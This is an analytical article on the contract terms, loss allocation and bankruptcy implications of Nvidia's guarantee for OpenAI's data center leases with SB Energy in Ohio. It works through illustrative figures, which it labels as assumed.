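According to The Next Web, SB Energy must first try to relet the site at the same price, then try to sell it, and Nvidia pays only the shortfall that remains.

The readable contract presents reletting and selling as alternatives, not successive steps, and Nvidia picks between them. The phrase "at the same price" doesn't appear in it. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), a briefing for institutional investors, quotes the relevant passage of the 8-K. Nvidia pays an amount "generally equal to any shortfall" between the guaranteed minimum value and what the landlord recovers through "a replacement lease or sale".

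The two accounts agree on most points. In both, the process starts when OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay, Nvidia has the same five choices, a deferral lasts at most a year, and the guarantee applies only to finished buildings.

The fixed order may well be in the passages Nvidia redacted, which include the detailed terms of reletting, sale and rejection. Whoever drafted the 8-K presumably had the full text. The unredacted text also gives slight support for this. The list of five options gives the choice to Nvidia alone, but the terms for reletting begin "If Guarantor or Landlord elects the Relet Option", so the landlord must have some way of starting a reletting itself. Perhaps, if Nvidia lets the lease end, the landlord has to look for a tenant at the old rent, and then for a buyer, before it can claim the rest.

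If that is right, The Next Web described one possible sequence under the contract as though it were the only one. A lender can rely on the general principle that Nvidia makes up a shortfall, but shouldn't assume that SB Energy always has to try both steps or that Nvidia will always wait for both before paying.

### Which money goes first

After a trigger event, project agreement costs keep coming due while the building stands empty, and the covered loss amount is due once, at the end.

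Nvidia pays project agreement costs only after the landlord has used up the tenant's security deposit and the debt service reserve account. Project finance lenders commonly require a borrower to set aside such a reserve, often about six months of loan payments, so that a short interruption in income doesn't cause a default.

Suppose these costs are $150 million a month, the deposit is $300 million and the reserve account holds $450 million. The deposit and reserve would last five months. After that, the landlord would also have to use its own money for costs during a period that Nvidia redacted. This order of payment doesn't seem to apply during a deferral, when Nvidia pays its share from the start.

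The landlord also can't use the deposit until the trigger event, and then only for project agreement costs. Under an ordinary lease, a landlord can often take missed rent out of the deposit straight away. Here the deposit should still be full when the trigger event occurs, so it takes longer before Nvidia has to contribute. The landlord must also make reasonable efforts to keep the costs down, perhaps by reselling power that an empty building doesn't need.

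Section 8 requires the landlord to pursue the tenant's parent and the tenant's insurance at the same time, as long as Nvidia has kept up with a redacted set of payments. The landlord must notify Nvidia when it starts each claim and keep it informed.

The landlord must pursue these claims "concurrently", so it doesn't have to resolve them before Nvidia pays. This matters a lot to lenders, because a claim against a bankrupt OpenAI could take years. The insurance is unlikely to help much, because business interruption policies usually pay out after physical damage such as a fire, not when a tenant runs out of money.

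Money that the landlord collects from either source before Nvidia pays the covered loss amount lowers the liability cap. If it arrives afterwards, the landlord must give it to Nvidia.

### An example with a $12 billion guarantee

Nvidia redacted the formula for the covered loss amount, so every figure here is invented. Suppose that one phase has a guaranteed minimum value of $12 billion and a liability cap of the same size, and that the formula is a simple shortfall:

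$$
\text{Nvidia pays} = \min\bigl(\text{liability cap},\ \max(0,\ \text{guaranteed minimum value} - \text{value recovered})\bigr)
$$

Nvidia pays $4 billion if a sale brings the landlord $8 billion after costs, and nothing if it brings $13 billion. If the landlord recovers nothing, the shortfall is $12 billion, which reaches the cap. Interest or anything else the actual formula added would then not increase the payment unless it fell under the contract's redacted exception.

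Now let the landlord collect $1 billion from the tenant's parent before Nvidia pays. The cap falls to $11 billion.

| Landlord's net sale proceeds | Shortfall | Nvidia pays, cap at $12 billion | Nvidia pays, cap at $11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | none | nothing | nothing |
| $8 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $11 billion |
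| nothing | $12 billion | $12 billion | $11 billion |

*Own arithmetic on assumed figures.*

The lower cap helps Nvidia only if the building is nearly worthless. If the building sells for $8 billion, the $4 billion shortfall is far below either cap, so the parent's $1 billion doesn't change what Nvidia owes. The landlord receives $8 billion from the buyer, $1 billion from the parent and $4 billion from Nvidia, for a total of $13 billion, which is $1 billion more than the guaranteed minimum value.

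If the same $1 billion arrived a month after Nvidia had paid, the landlord would have to hand it over to Nvidia. The landlord would keep $12 billion, and Nvidia's net cost would be $3 billion. It would be odd for $1 billion to depend on which payment cleared first, so the redacted formula may subtract whatever the landlord has already collected. Nvidia's net cost would then be $3 billion whether the $1 billion arrived before or after it paid.

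The landlord's duty to pass money on to Nvidia appears to have no upper limit. If Nvidia had paid the landlord $4 billion and OpenAI's parent later paid it $6 billion, the landlord would have to give Nvidia the full $6 billion under the literal wording.

Reletting is harder to value than a sale because it requires converting years of future rent into a single sum. If a new tenant agreed to pay $900 million a year for one building for the remaining 15 years, that rent would be worth about $9.3 billion today at a 5% discount rate, and Nvidia would owe about $2.7 billion. At 9%, the rent would be worth about $7.3 billion, and Nvidia would owe about $4.7 billion. The contract fixes the discount rate, but Nvidia redacted it.

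The real formula may also account for the landlord's profit. The contract defines the landlord's annual rate of return on its own equity, excluding borrowed money, and names the Excel function for calculating it. The unredacted text never uses this definition, so a redacted passage must. Nvidia might get a share of the proceeds when a sale goes very well, in which case the $13 billion sale could leave it with a gain. Or the landlord might be entitled to a minimum return, in which case Nvidia could owe more than $4 billion after the $8 billion sale.

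### Where the process could break down

The requirement that the landlord "actually intends" to end the lease could lead to a dispute. A sensible landlord would probably keep negotiating a rescue with OpenAI while preparing its claim, and Nvidia could cite those talks as evidence that the landlord hadn't made up its mind. OpenAI might also deny being in default. If the lease allowed it to withhold rent over repeated power failures, and it did so for that reason, there would be no monetary default and no trigger event.

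New York law governs such disputes, and they generally go to courts in New York City without a jury. The loser pays the winner's reasonable legal costs. There is an exception to the rule about courts, but Nvidia redacted it. It may provide a faster procedure for certain questions.

A disagreement about the delivery conditions could be worse for the landlord, because Nvidia would help decide whether the building had met them. The contract treats Nvidia as the tenant for this purpose, so Nvidia can determine that the building has failed a test that its own payment depends on. The steps for resolving the landlord's objection are redacted. There should be little to dispute if OpenAI had occupied the building for five years, though there might be a lot if OpenAI abandoned it a week before the handover.

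Changing the lease is a more ordinary danger for the landlord. A tenant in difficulty usually asks for relief, such as six months of reduced rent, and a landlord may agree in a hurry. Nvidia isn't liable for terms "set forth in or resulting from" a change it hasn't consented to in writing, and it could argue that a later default resulted from that change. Nvidia therefore has a say in any attempt to rescue the lease, even before it owes anything.

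Under the unredacted text, if the lease is amended without Nvidia's approval, the guarantee doesn't cover the effects of that amendment but otherwise stays in place. But Nvidia redacted the sentences before and after that rule, along with the list of defenses it gives up as guarantor. That list matters because, under the general law of guarantees, changing the underlying contract without the guarantor's consent can release the guarantor completely unless it has waived that protection.

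The clause also includes a promise by the tenant, OpenAI's affiliate, not to amend the agreements, but the published signature page has lines only for Nvidia and the landlord. The tenant is therefore bound only if it made the promise somewhere else, perhaps in the lease. The landlord can reduce these risks by asking Nvidia to certify that the guarantee is unmodified and in full force. The landlord may ask once a year, and also whenever it sells or refinances the building.

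A slow sale shifts losses from Nvidia to the landlord, because the guaranteed minimum value keeps falling until Nvidia pays. In the $12 billion example, with 15 years left and an even decline to zero, the guaranteed value falls by $800 million a year. If finding a buyer takes 18 months, it drops to $10.8 billion, and a sale for $8 billion leaves a shortfall of $2.8 billion instead of $4 billion. The landlord loses $1.2 billion by waiting, and may also have paid interest on its loans during that time.

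The landlord would therefore do better to sell quickly, even at a poor price. An immediate sale for $7 billion would give it $12 billion in total, with Nvidia paying $5 billion. Waiting 18 months to sell for $8 billion would give it $10.8 billion, with Nvidia paying $2.8 billion. Nvidia would prefer to wait, so the redacted sale terms presumably include a minimum price, a deadline or a right for Nvidia to reject bids. Otherwise the parties would be in dispute from the first day. Having nine buildings for sale at once would add to the pressure.

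SB Energy's lenders can't easily bypass these steps by seizing the building, because any agreement with a lender that holds a mortgage on it must leave Nvidia's rights under the guarantee intact. The lenders have reason to care about the delays, since 李 reported that SB Energy's draft prospectus described its ability to finance the Ohio project as heavily dependent on the guarantee. If Nvidia owed a covered loss amount and didn't pay, the landlord would have to give notice and wait through another period, whose length is redacted, before it could treat Nvidia as in default and sue.

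## Who bears the loss in each kind of failure

Nvidia would pay the landlord, which would normally have to repay its lenders before SB Energy's owners could take any money out. So if a building loses value, the owners lose first, and the lenders lose only after the owners' stake is gone. Nvidia's guarantee protects both groups, but probably only once the building is finished.

The first example assumes that OpenAI becomes insolvent with 15 years left on one lease. The landlord has $12 billion invested in the building, $9 billion of it from lenders and $3 billion from the owners. Nvidia guarantees a minimum value of $12 billion, and the simple shortfall formula from the earlier example determines its payment. The example for the unfinished building assumes instead that work stops after $6 billion of spending, three quarters of it borrowed.

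| What happens | SB Energy's owners | Lenders | Nvidia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building is never finished, and the remains sell for $1 billion | Lose $1.5 billion | Lose $3.5 billion | Owes no covered loss amount | Loses the capacity it had planned to use |
| OpenAI defaults while demand is strong, and the building sells for $13 billion | Gain $1 billion | Lose nothing | Pays no covered loss amount | Loses the building and owes fairly little |
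| OpenAI defaults while demand is weak, and the building sells for $5 billion | Lose nothing | Lose nothing | Pays $7 billion | Owes Nvidia $7 billion |
| The loss exceeds a liability cap of $8 billion, and the building sells for $0.5 billion | Lose $3 billion | Lose $0.5 billion | Pays $8 billion | Owes Nvidia $8 billion, and the landlord more |

*Own arithmetic on assumed figures, before interest, running bills and lost profits.*

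SB Energy's owners include SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia. OpenAI contributed $500 million of the January investment and also holds warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports the value of those warrants. Cape Fear Advisors found in the filing that Nvidia has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares when SB Energy goes public. If a failure in Ohio lowered SB Energy's share price, Nvidia would also lose money on its shares, and that loss would not count toward the $105 billion limit.

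### A data center that is never finished

Nvidia owes no covered loss amount until a data center has met its delivery conditions. If construction stops for good, the owners and lenders lose whatever part of their spending they can't recover by selling the site.

SB Energy warned in its share-sale filing that it could give no assurance of completing its projects on time "or at all", Latitude Media reported. Power is the obvious weak point. SB Energy will neither own nor operate the gas plants that are meant to supply most of the campus. In its November filing, which Cape Fear Advisors quoted, it disclosed that it had no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding or building them. Earlier that month SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment, though SB Energy says it still has access to the turbines it needs. A building without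 electricity would presumably fail the delivery conditions, so SB Energy could complete its own part of the work and still have no claim on Nvidia.

The leases give OpenAI termination rights tied to milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so the landlord could also lose both its tenant and its guarantee if the building is late.

OpenAI might also default after a lease has commenced but before the building has passed its tests. Under the contract, the parties would then apply the delivery conditions as though the lease were still in effect and Nvidia were the tenant, so the landlord could finish the building first and claim afterwards. If finishing it cost another $2 billion and the completed building would sell for only $5 billion, then with a $12 billion guarantee Nvidia would pay the $7 billion difference, so lenders would have good reason to advance the $2 billion. But they would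 be paying to complete a building without a tenant, and Nvidia could dispute whether it had passed. If OpenAI failed before the lease commenced, the guarantee would generally not be in force.

A redacted clause might change this. The contract defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", which, judging by its name, is due if the arrangement ends before the building is ready. Nvidia redacted all the components of the payment, and the term doesn't appear again in the readable text, so outsiders can't tell who would pay it or when. Nvidia makes most of the payment promises in this contract, which suggests that it would pay this one too. The amount might be small, such as a share of the spending on a building that both sides agree to abandon.

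Nvidia probably has little or no exposure before the buildings are completed, since The Next Web and Nvidia both describe the guarantee as tied to finished buildings and commenced leases. But the published text doesn't rule out a large commitment before then.

SoftBank may end up carrying some of the lenders' risk. Project finance lenders often ask a developer's parent to promise that it will complete the building or repay the loan. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SB Energy already relies on such a guarantee from a parent company for a different project. If SoftBank gave one in Ohio, it would bear the $3.5 billion that the lenders lose in the table's first row. Under the terms Pike County proposed in November, SB Energy would also owe the county $120 million in payments in lieu of taxes by September 2029, whether or not any building is operating.

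### Default while demand is strong

If OpenAI defaults but other companies want the space, the landlord, the lenders and Nvidia lose fairly little. The landlord finds a tenant or a buyer at a good price, the lenders get their money back, and Nvidia owes no covered loss amount. Nvidia might still pay some running bills while the building is empty, once the deposit and the reserve account are used up.

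In the table, the owners even gain $1 billion. They might have to share it with Nvidia under the redacted formula, and if OpenAI were in bankruptcy, its other creditors might get the benefit instead, as explained below.

### Default while demand is weak, and losses above the cap

In a slump, Nvidia bears most of the loss. In the table's example, the building sells for $5 billion and Nvidia pays $7 billion, so the landlord gets its $12 billion back. On these assumptions, SB Energy's owners keep their investment intact.

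They would still lose the profit they had expected from the lease. SB Energy puts its backlog of contracted business at $439 billion, mostly data center leases, and the related data center construction spending at $173 billion, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the November filing. If that spending is spread evenly over SB Energy's 8.8 gigawatts of contracted capacity, the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia guarantees account for about $84 billion. Latitude Media reported that data centers make up $430 billion of the backlog, and the same calculation gives about $208 billion of revenue for the guaranteed capacity. The $105 billion limit is therefore larger than the likely cost of the buildings, perhaps because it also includes power and transmission, but only about half of the revenue SB Energy hopes to collect.

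The landlord's loss could exceed Nvidia's payment in two ways. First, Nvidia's liability may be capped below the guaranteed minimum value, which the redactions leave possible. In the table's last row, the cap is $8 billion, so the owners lose their whole $3 billion before the lenders lose anything, and the lenders lose nothing as long as the building sells for at least $1 billion.

The second is a loan that shrinks more slowly than the guarantee. Suppose the landlord initially borrowed $11 billion at 6%, with level payments over 20 years, and a $12 billion guarantee declined evenly to zero over the same period. After ten years the landlord would still owe about $7.1 billion, but Nvidia would guarantee only $6 billion. If the building were then worthless, the lenders would lose $1.1 billion. Lenders who have seen the unpublished schedule can avoid this by requiring faster repayment, which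 leaves less of the rent for the owners.

### What OpenAI's promise to repay is worth

Two promises from OpenAI could reduce Nvidia's final loss: the tenant parent guaranty, which benefits the landlord, and the promise to repay Nvidia.

A guarantor that pays someone else's debt can normally take over the creditor's rights (subrogation). In section 5 of the contract, Nvidia agrees not to do this. It must "look solely to Tenant and/or Tenant Parent" for repayment, so it has no claim on the building or on SB Energy.

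Nvidia's claim also ranks behind the landlord's. If OpenAI repaid Nvidia $500 million while Nvidia still owed the landlord part of the covered loss amount, Nvidia would have to pass that money to the landlord, and it would count towards what Nvidia still owed. After Nvidia has paid in full, the landlord must give Nvidia whatever it later collects from the tenant's parent. But the landlord keeps any earlier claims against the tenant, such as for damage to the building, and under the wording of section 5 those still rank ahead of Nvidia's.

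OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia matters much more if OpenAI has money. Suppose OpenAI decided in 2033 that it no longer needed a building and stopped paying, while its business as a whole was healthy. Nvidia would pay $7 billion in the slump example and could then recover all of it from OpenAI, though perhaps only after a lawsuit. The promise's most useful effect is probably to remove OpenAI's incentive to drop an expensive lease whenever rents fall, since walking away would save it nothing.

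If OpenAI is insolvent, Nvidia becomes one creditor among many. If creditors without collateral receive 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia gets $1.4 billion back and loses $5.6 billion. The blog post *The Chipmaker Turned Guarantor* and The Next Web both doubted that the claim would be worth much. They are probably right, although an insolvent OpenAI would still have valuable models and many customers. Nvidia's recovery would depend heavily on how many lenders had collateral and would be paid first, such as those who had financed the chips.

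Nvidia could have limited its losses by taking collateral of its own. For its older guarantees to smaller cloud companies, worth up to $3.5 billion, those companies have put $712 million in escrow, about 20% of the total. The quarterly report mentions nothing similar for Ohio. The contract refers to a separate, unpublished letter agreement between Nvidia and a party whose name is redacted. That letter might contain OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia and some security for that promise.

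### What bankruptcy law does to the lease

US bankruptcy law would let OpenAI decide on each lease separately. Under section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt tenant can keep a lease if it makes up the missed payments, or reject it and leave. For commercial property, the tenant has 120 days to choose, and the court can add another 90. It generally has to pay rent that comes due in the meantime.

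The tenant can also keep a lease and transfer it to another company, usually even if the lease forbids this. If OpenAI's rent were $1.3 billion a year and other companies would pay $1.6 billion, OpenAI could sell the lease. SB Energy would then have a new tenant at the old rent, and OpenAI's creditors would benefit from the higher market price. Nvidia would probably owe no covered loss amount.

If the market had fallen, OpenAI would reject the lease. Rejection counts as a breach, so the landlord can claim damages, but section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code limits the claim for future rent. The limit is one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. The landlord can also claim any rent that was already overdue.

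With 15 years left at $1.3 billion a year, the future rent adds up to $19.5 billion. Fifteen percent of the remaining term is 2.25 years, so the landlord can claim at most:

$$
2.25 \times \$1.3\ \text{billion} \approx \$2.9\ \text{billion}
$$

If creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar, the landlord collects about $585 million. It may well find another tenant, but if it doesn't, it has lost $19.5 billion of rent and recovered 3% of it. (Courts disagree over whether the 15% refers to time or to rent. With a level rent the answer is the same.)

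Congress wrote this limit to stop a landlord with a very long lease from claiming so much that a bankrupt company's other creditors get little. Courts have generally refused to let a guarantor that isn't bankrupt benefit from it, so if Nvidia owed $7 billion, it generally couldn't use the limit to reduce the bill to $2.9 billion. The freeze on lawsuits against a bankrupt company doesn't normally protect its guarantors either, although judges have extended it to them in unusual cases.

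The tenant parent guaranty protects the landlord less, because if the parent went bankrupt together with the tenant, most courts would apply the same limit to the landlord's claim against the parent. Nvidia would then be the only one of the three that could still owe the landlord a large sum.

Nvidia's guarantee shouldn't end if the tenant rejects the lease in bankruptcy. The guarantee terminates if the tenant ends the lease "in accordance with the terms thereof", but a rejection is a breach. A trigger event, however, requires the landlord to have the right to end the lease under "the terms of the Lease", and bankruptcy law usually stops the landlord from using that right. Nvidia could argue that the landlord therefore doesn't have the right, but that reading would make the clause useless in the situation it was written for.

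The limit might also reduce Nvidia's own claim for repayment. Under section 502(e), if a court disallows part of a creditor's claim, anyone else liable for the same debt can't recover that part from the bankrupt company either. OpenAI's other creditors could argue that the landlord's $2.9 billion limit therefore applies to Nvidia's $7 billion claim. If they succeeded, Nvidia would get back at most about $585 million instead of $1.4 billion. Nvidia could reply that the debts are different because it guaranteed the value of a building and never owed OpenAI's rent. The press's distinction between backing the buildings and backing OpenAI could therefore change Nvidia's recovery on a single lease by several hundred million dollars.

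### Why the losses would tend to come together

A slump in AI demand that caused OpenAI to fail and left its buildings hard to let would also cut Nvidia's chip sales. According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (July 2026), the problem with such deals is that if either company gets into trouble, both do.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that OpenAI defaults at some point, a 25% chance that the market is weak at that time, and a $60 billion payment by Nvidia if both happen. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance of both would be 5%, and Nvidia's expected cost would be $3 billion. If four out of five OpenAI defaults happened in a weak market, the chance of both would be 16%, and the expected cost would be $9.6 billion. These probabilities are invented, but estimating the two risks separately and multiplying them will understate Nvidia's expected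 cost.

A slump would also make several of Nvidia's other commitments more expensive. It has promised to buy $36 billion of computing time from AI cloud companies, an obligation that shrinks as other customers use the capacity, so Nvidia would have to pay for more of it if those customers disappeared. It also orders components years ahead, and its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. Nearly all of those orders fall due before the first Ohio guarantee starts or soon after, but Nvidia will presumably have placed others by then. Its $30 billion stake in OpenAI, which *The Chipmaker Turned Guarantor* counts among the likely losses, might be worth very little.

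The same post compares Nvidia with AIG, the insurer that nearly collapsed in 2008 after guaranteeing mortgage investments. AIG had to hand over cash as soon as its credit rating fell, long before most of the losses were final. The readable part of Nvidia's contract contains no such requirement. Nvidia would therefore have months to prepare before paying for a covered loss, though it would still have to pay in a bad year.

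If OpenAI failed, SoftBank would be in difficulty too. According to the post, it borrowed $40 billion for one year in March 2026 to increase its stake in OpenAI. If some of the Ohio buildings were still under construction, lenders might be counting on SoftBank, as the parent company, to finish them when it had just lost a large part of its wealth.

### Whether another tenant would take over

OpenAI could also fail while demand for AI stayed strong. *The Chipmaker Turned Guarantor* cites projections that OpenAI will spend $121 billion on computing in 2028 and lose $74 billion that year. With losses that large, it could run out of money after one failed funding round. It could also lose its customers to Anthropic or Google, and whichever company gained them would then need more data centers.

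Suitable sites are currently scarce. More than 500 US jurisdictions ban or restrict data centers, The Next Web reported. Elon Musk, whose companies run large data centers, wrote in November that rents were rising for large connected blocks of computing power and falling for small amounts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The Ohio campus would offer the large kind, with its grid connection and permits already in place.

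Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when the deal was signed, raised the question of what happens if OpenAI stops using the site. The State of AI reports his answer, which is that CUDA, the software platform for Nvidia's chips, supports many kinds of work, so many companies could use a building full of Nvidia systems. A building full of specialized chips might suit only one company. The argument is good as long as the new tenant can also get the systems, since OpenAI's lenders might have repossessed the ones in the building.

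The argument is strongest for a default in the next few years. A power shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that power will be short in 2038, by which time many other sites may have opened. The buildings will also be older, and *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm White & Case, lists rapid change in chip technology among the reasons owners may struggle to refinance older data centers. But the amount Nvidia guarantees should have fallen considerably by then, so an older building could sell for much less without costing Nvidia anything.

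Nvidia's loss depends a good deal on why OpenAI fails. Nvidia would probably pay little if a rival beat OpenAI, but it could owe tens of billions of dollars if demand for AI fell.

### What lenders can rely on

By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have announced a loan or bond for the Ohio buildings, so rating agencies had no such debt to assess. Nobody outside the negotiations yet knows how much a lender would offer against Nvidia's guarantee or at what interest rate.

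SB Energy will need a lot of outside money. At the end of September it had about $1 billion of freely available cash and $4.6 billion of debt, according to Quartr's summary. It may also have to wait for money from its share sale, which The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* says could slip into 2027. Nvidia's second $1.5 billion depends on that sale, and the agreement lapses if the sale hasn't closed by May 15, 2027.

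SB Energy has little experience financing data centers, though it has relationships with many banks. In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, a document for a federal permitting program, it reported raising over $17 billion from more than 25 lenders, including JPMorgan and several large Japanese banks. The law firm Milbank (2026) described a bond issue in May, for an Austin site with 50 megawatts of IT load, as SB Energy's largest project financing to date. The part of the Ohio campus that Nvidia guarantees is 85 times as big as the Austin site.

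*NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, by the research firm Futurum, argues that the guarantee suits lenders because banks know how to lend for 30 years against land, buildings and grid connections, and Nvidia has taken on the hard part, the risk of the tenant. That is true of lending against ordinary warehouses and offices, but it is less certain for data centers of this size in rural Ohio, because hardly any have ever been sold. If banks were confident of the resale value, they would have had less need for Nvidia to guarantee it.

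Lenders also keep some exposure to OpenAI despite the guarantee. SB Energy says in its IPO filing that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026). White & Case says data center lenders in general now look more closely at the credit of customers, contractors and suppliers.

Under the contract, the landlord may show the guarantee to lenders who agree to keep it confidential, so they can presumably read the formula and the schedule of guaranteed values that the public can't. Nvidia must also sign a reasonable agreement with a mortgage lender that recognizes both sides' rights. The landlord may tell a potential buyer of a building only that the guarantee exists, but needs Nvidia's consent to reveal the terms.

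The greatest difficulty for lenders is that they will have to advance billions of dollars for each building before its lease starts and Nvidia's guarantee takes effect. SB Energy might therefore take out an expensive construction loan first, then a cheaper long-term loan once the building has passed its tests. Nvidia's guarantee would support the second loan. Lenders making the first would have to rely on SB Energy, on whatever SoftBank is willing to promise, and on the gas plants arriving in time.

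## How to tell this guarantee from ordinary lease credit support

Most commercial landlords want some protection against a tenant who stops paying. They usually ask for a cash deposit, a letter of credit from a bank or a guarantee from the tenant's parent company. Journalists tend to call any of these a backstop, and they use the same word for Nvidia's promise in Ohio. The word doesn't tell a lender when money would arrive or how much it would be. These questions do:

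- What has to happen before anybody pays?
- How much is then due?
- Who has to try to reduce the loss first?
- Can the guarantor take over the lease?
- Does the amount fall over time?
- Who repays the guarantor?

### Deposits, letters of credit and parent guarantees

| | Security deposit | Letter of credit | Parent's rent guarantee | Nvidia's Ohio guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually any missed payment or damage | A written demand with the right documents | Usually any breach of the lease | Insolvency or uncured non-payment, if the landlord may and intends to end the lease |
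| Amount due | What the tenant owes, up to the deposit | What the landlord demands, up to the letter's limit | Whatever the tenant owes | A shortfall in value, up to a cap, plus certain bills |
| Who acts first | Nobody | Nobody, apart from the paperwork | Depends on the lease and state law | The landlord, in most cases |
| Takeover of the lease | No | No | Only if the parties agree | Yes |
| Decline | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, as less rent remains | Yes, by a schedule |
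| Who repays | Nobody, since it is the tenant's money | The tenant, often from collateral | The tenant, if it can | OpenAI, if it can |

*The first three columns describe common practice, and individual leases vary.*

A deposit is the safest of the four for the landlord, who already has the money, but it is also the smallest. On a lease at $1 billion a year, a $500 million deposit would cover six months of rent while the landlord looks for another tenant.

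Under a letter of credit, the bank pays if the landlord's documents match the letter's terms, even if the tenant insists that it owes nothing. If OpenAI rightfully withheld rent over power failures, Nvidia would owe nothing under its guarantee, but a bank that had issued a letter of credit would normally still pay on a proper demand, and OpenAI would have to sue to get the money back.

OpenAI may replace Nvidia's guarantee with a letter of credit, but that would be expensive. If a bank charged 1.5% a year, a $10 billion letter would cost $150 million annually, and the bank would probably want a lot of collateral from a tenant without an investment-grade rating. Nvidia redacted part of the clause on substitutes, including any size requirement. A lender would want to know whether a substitute must match the guaranteed minimum value at the time, because a smaller letter could leave the landlord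 with less money, even though it would be easier to collect on.

A parent's rent guarantee typically lets the landlord demand overdue rent from the parent as soon as the tenant's time to pay runs out, without ending the lease. How much the parent pays depends heavily on whether the landlord must look for a new tenant, which varies by US state. New York's highest court held in *Holy Properties v. Kenneth Cole Productions* (1995) that a commercial landlord may leave the space empty and keep charging rent. The Ohio Supreme Court held in *Frenchtown Square Partnership v. Lemstone* (2003) that a commercial landlord must make reasonable efforts to find a new tenant, unless the lease provides otherwise. New York law governs Nvidia's guarantee, but OpenAI's lease is unpublished, so the public can't tell which rule applies to the rent.

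Nvidia's guarantee requires more work from the landlord than any of the other three. The Free Press Journal reported that SB Energy must try to relet or sell the site before Nvidia owes anything. That is roughly right for the covered loss amount, but Nvidia has to pay some of the running bills earlier. Techstrong IT was more careful about the amount, writing that Nvidia could be responsible for "part of any shortfall", since each guarantee has a liability cap.

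Nvidia's right to take over the lease also sets it apart from most guarantors. A parent company that guarantees rent can end up paying for an empty building it has no right to use. Taking over as tenant is one of Nvidia's five choices after a default.

Nvidia writes in its August quarterly report that its exposure "declines as OpenAI fulfills its lease payments", but under the contract the amount declines on a schedule of dates. The two descriptions should match as long as OpenAI pays on time. They could differ after a default, because OpenAI's payments would stop but the scheduled dates would keep passing. In that case, the contract would govern.

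### One default under two guarantees

Suppose a tenant paying $1 billion a year defaults with ten years left on its lease, and the landlord immediately finds a replacement at $700 million a year. How much would a guarantor owe if it had guaranteed the full rent, and how much if it had guaranteed a minimum value of $8 billion?

Before discounting, the old lease would have brought in another $10 billion, and the new one brings in $7 billion. The rent guarantor owes the $3 billion difference, at $300 million a year. The residual value guarantor owes $1 billion, the difference between the $8 billion minimum and the $7 billion from the new lease.

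| What the landlord finds | Full rent guarantee | Residual value guarantee, $8 billion minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant at $1 billion a year, at once | nothing | nothing |
| A tenant at $850 million a year, at once | $1.5 billion | nothing |
| A tenant at $700 million a year, at once | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| A tenant at $700 million a year, after one empty year | $3.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
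| Nobody | $10 billion | $8 billion |

*Own arithmetic on assumed figures, undiscounted. The minimum stays at $8 billion throughout, and running bills are left out.*

In this example, the residual value guarantee works like the rent guarantee but with a $2 billion deductible. The landlord bears the first $2 billion of any loss, and the guarantor pays the rest. If the minimum were $10 billion, there would be no deductible, and both guarantors would owe the same amount in every row.

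Discounting changes the comparison a good deal because a residual value guarantor typically pays one lump sum, while a rent guarantor can spread its payments over ten years. At 7% a year, with rent paid at the end of each year, the old lease is worth about $7 billion today and the new one about $4.9 billion. The rent guarantor's ten payments of $300 million are worth $2.1 billion today. The $8 billion minimum is already in today's money, so it isn't discounted. If the formula compares it with the discounted value of the new lease, the residual value guarantor owes $3.1 billion at once. The residual value guarantee then costs $1 billion more than the rent guarantee, though it costs $2 billion less before discounting.

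A sale could reverse that again, because a buyer also pays for what the building will be worth after the lease ends. If that were $3 billion in ten years, it would add about $1.5 billion to the price today. The landlord would recover $6.4 billion, and the residual value guarantor would owe $1.6 billion. A rent guarantor gets no credit for the building's later value, because it promised only ten years of rent.

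| How the parties measure the loss | Full rent guarantee | $8 billion minimum | $7 billion minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | $3 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| Discounted at 7% | $2.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Discounted at 7%, with a sale that includes the building's later value | $2.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

*Own arithmetic on the same default, with a replacement tenant at $700 million a year. The last minimum is $7.02 billion before rounding.*

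The two guarantees therefore cost about the same when the guaranteed minimum is about equal to the present value of the remaining rent and the building's value after the lease is small or doesn't count. In the middle row of the last column, the two costs are equal.

A duty to relet matters more for a rent guarantee than for a residual value guarantee. If the landlord could leave the building empty, the rent guarantor would owe the full $10 billion instead of $3 billion. A residual value guarantee normally subtracts whatever the landlord recovers, and a guarantor in Nvidia's position can order a search for a tenant or a sale. The guarantor still depends on the landlord's effort, since a halfhearted search produces a low rent and a bigger shortfall.

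### How close the Ohio guarantee may be to a rent guarantee

SB Energy's contracted backlog implies about $208 billion of data center revenue from the capacity that Nvidia guarantees, or $10.4 billion a year over 20 years. Discounted at 7% a year, that revenue is worth roughly $110 billion at the start of the leases, close to the $105 billion limit on Nvidia's guarantees.

So at the outset Nvidia may have guaranteed an amount close to the value of the entire rent. This estimate is crude because it assumes level payments, spreads the backlog evenly across the campus, and may count some charges for power as rent. It also depends on the discount rate, coming to about $130 billion at 5% or $95 billion at 9%. Still, these numbers give little reason to assume from the name that a residual value guarantee is a much smaller promise than a rent guarantee.

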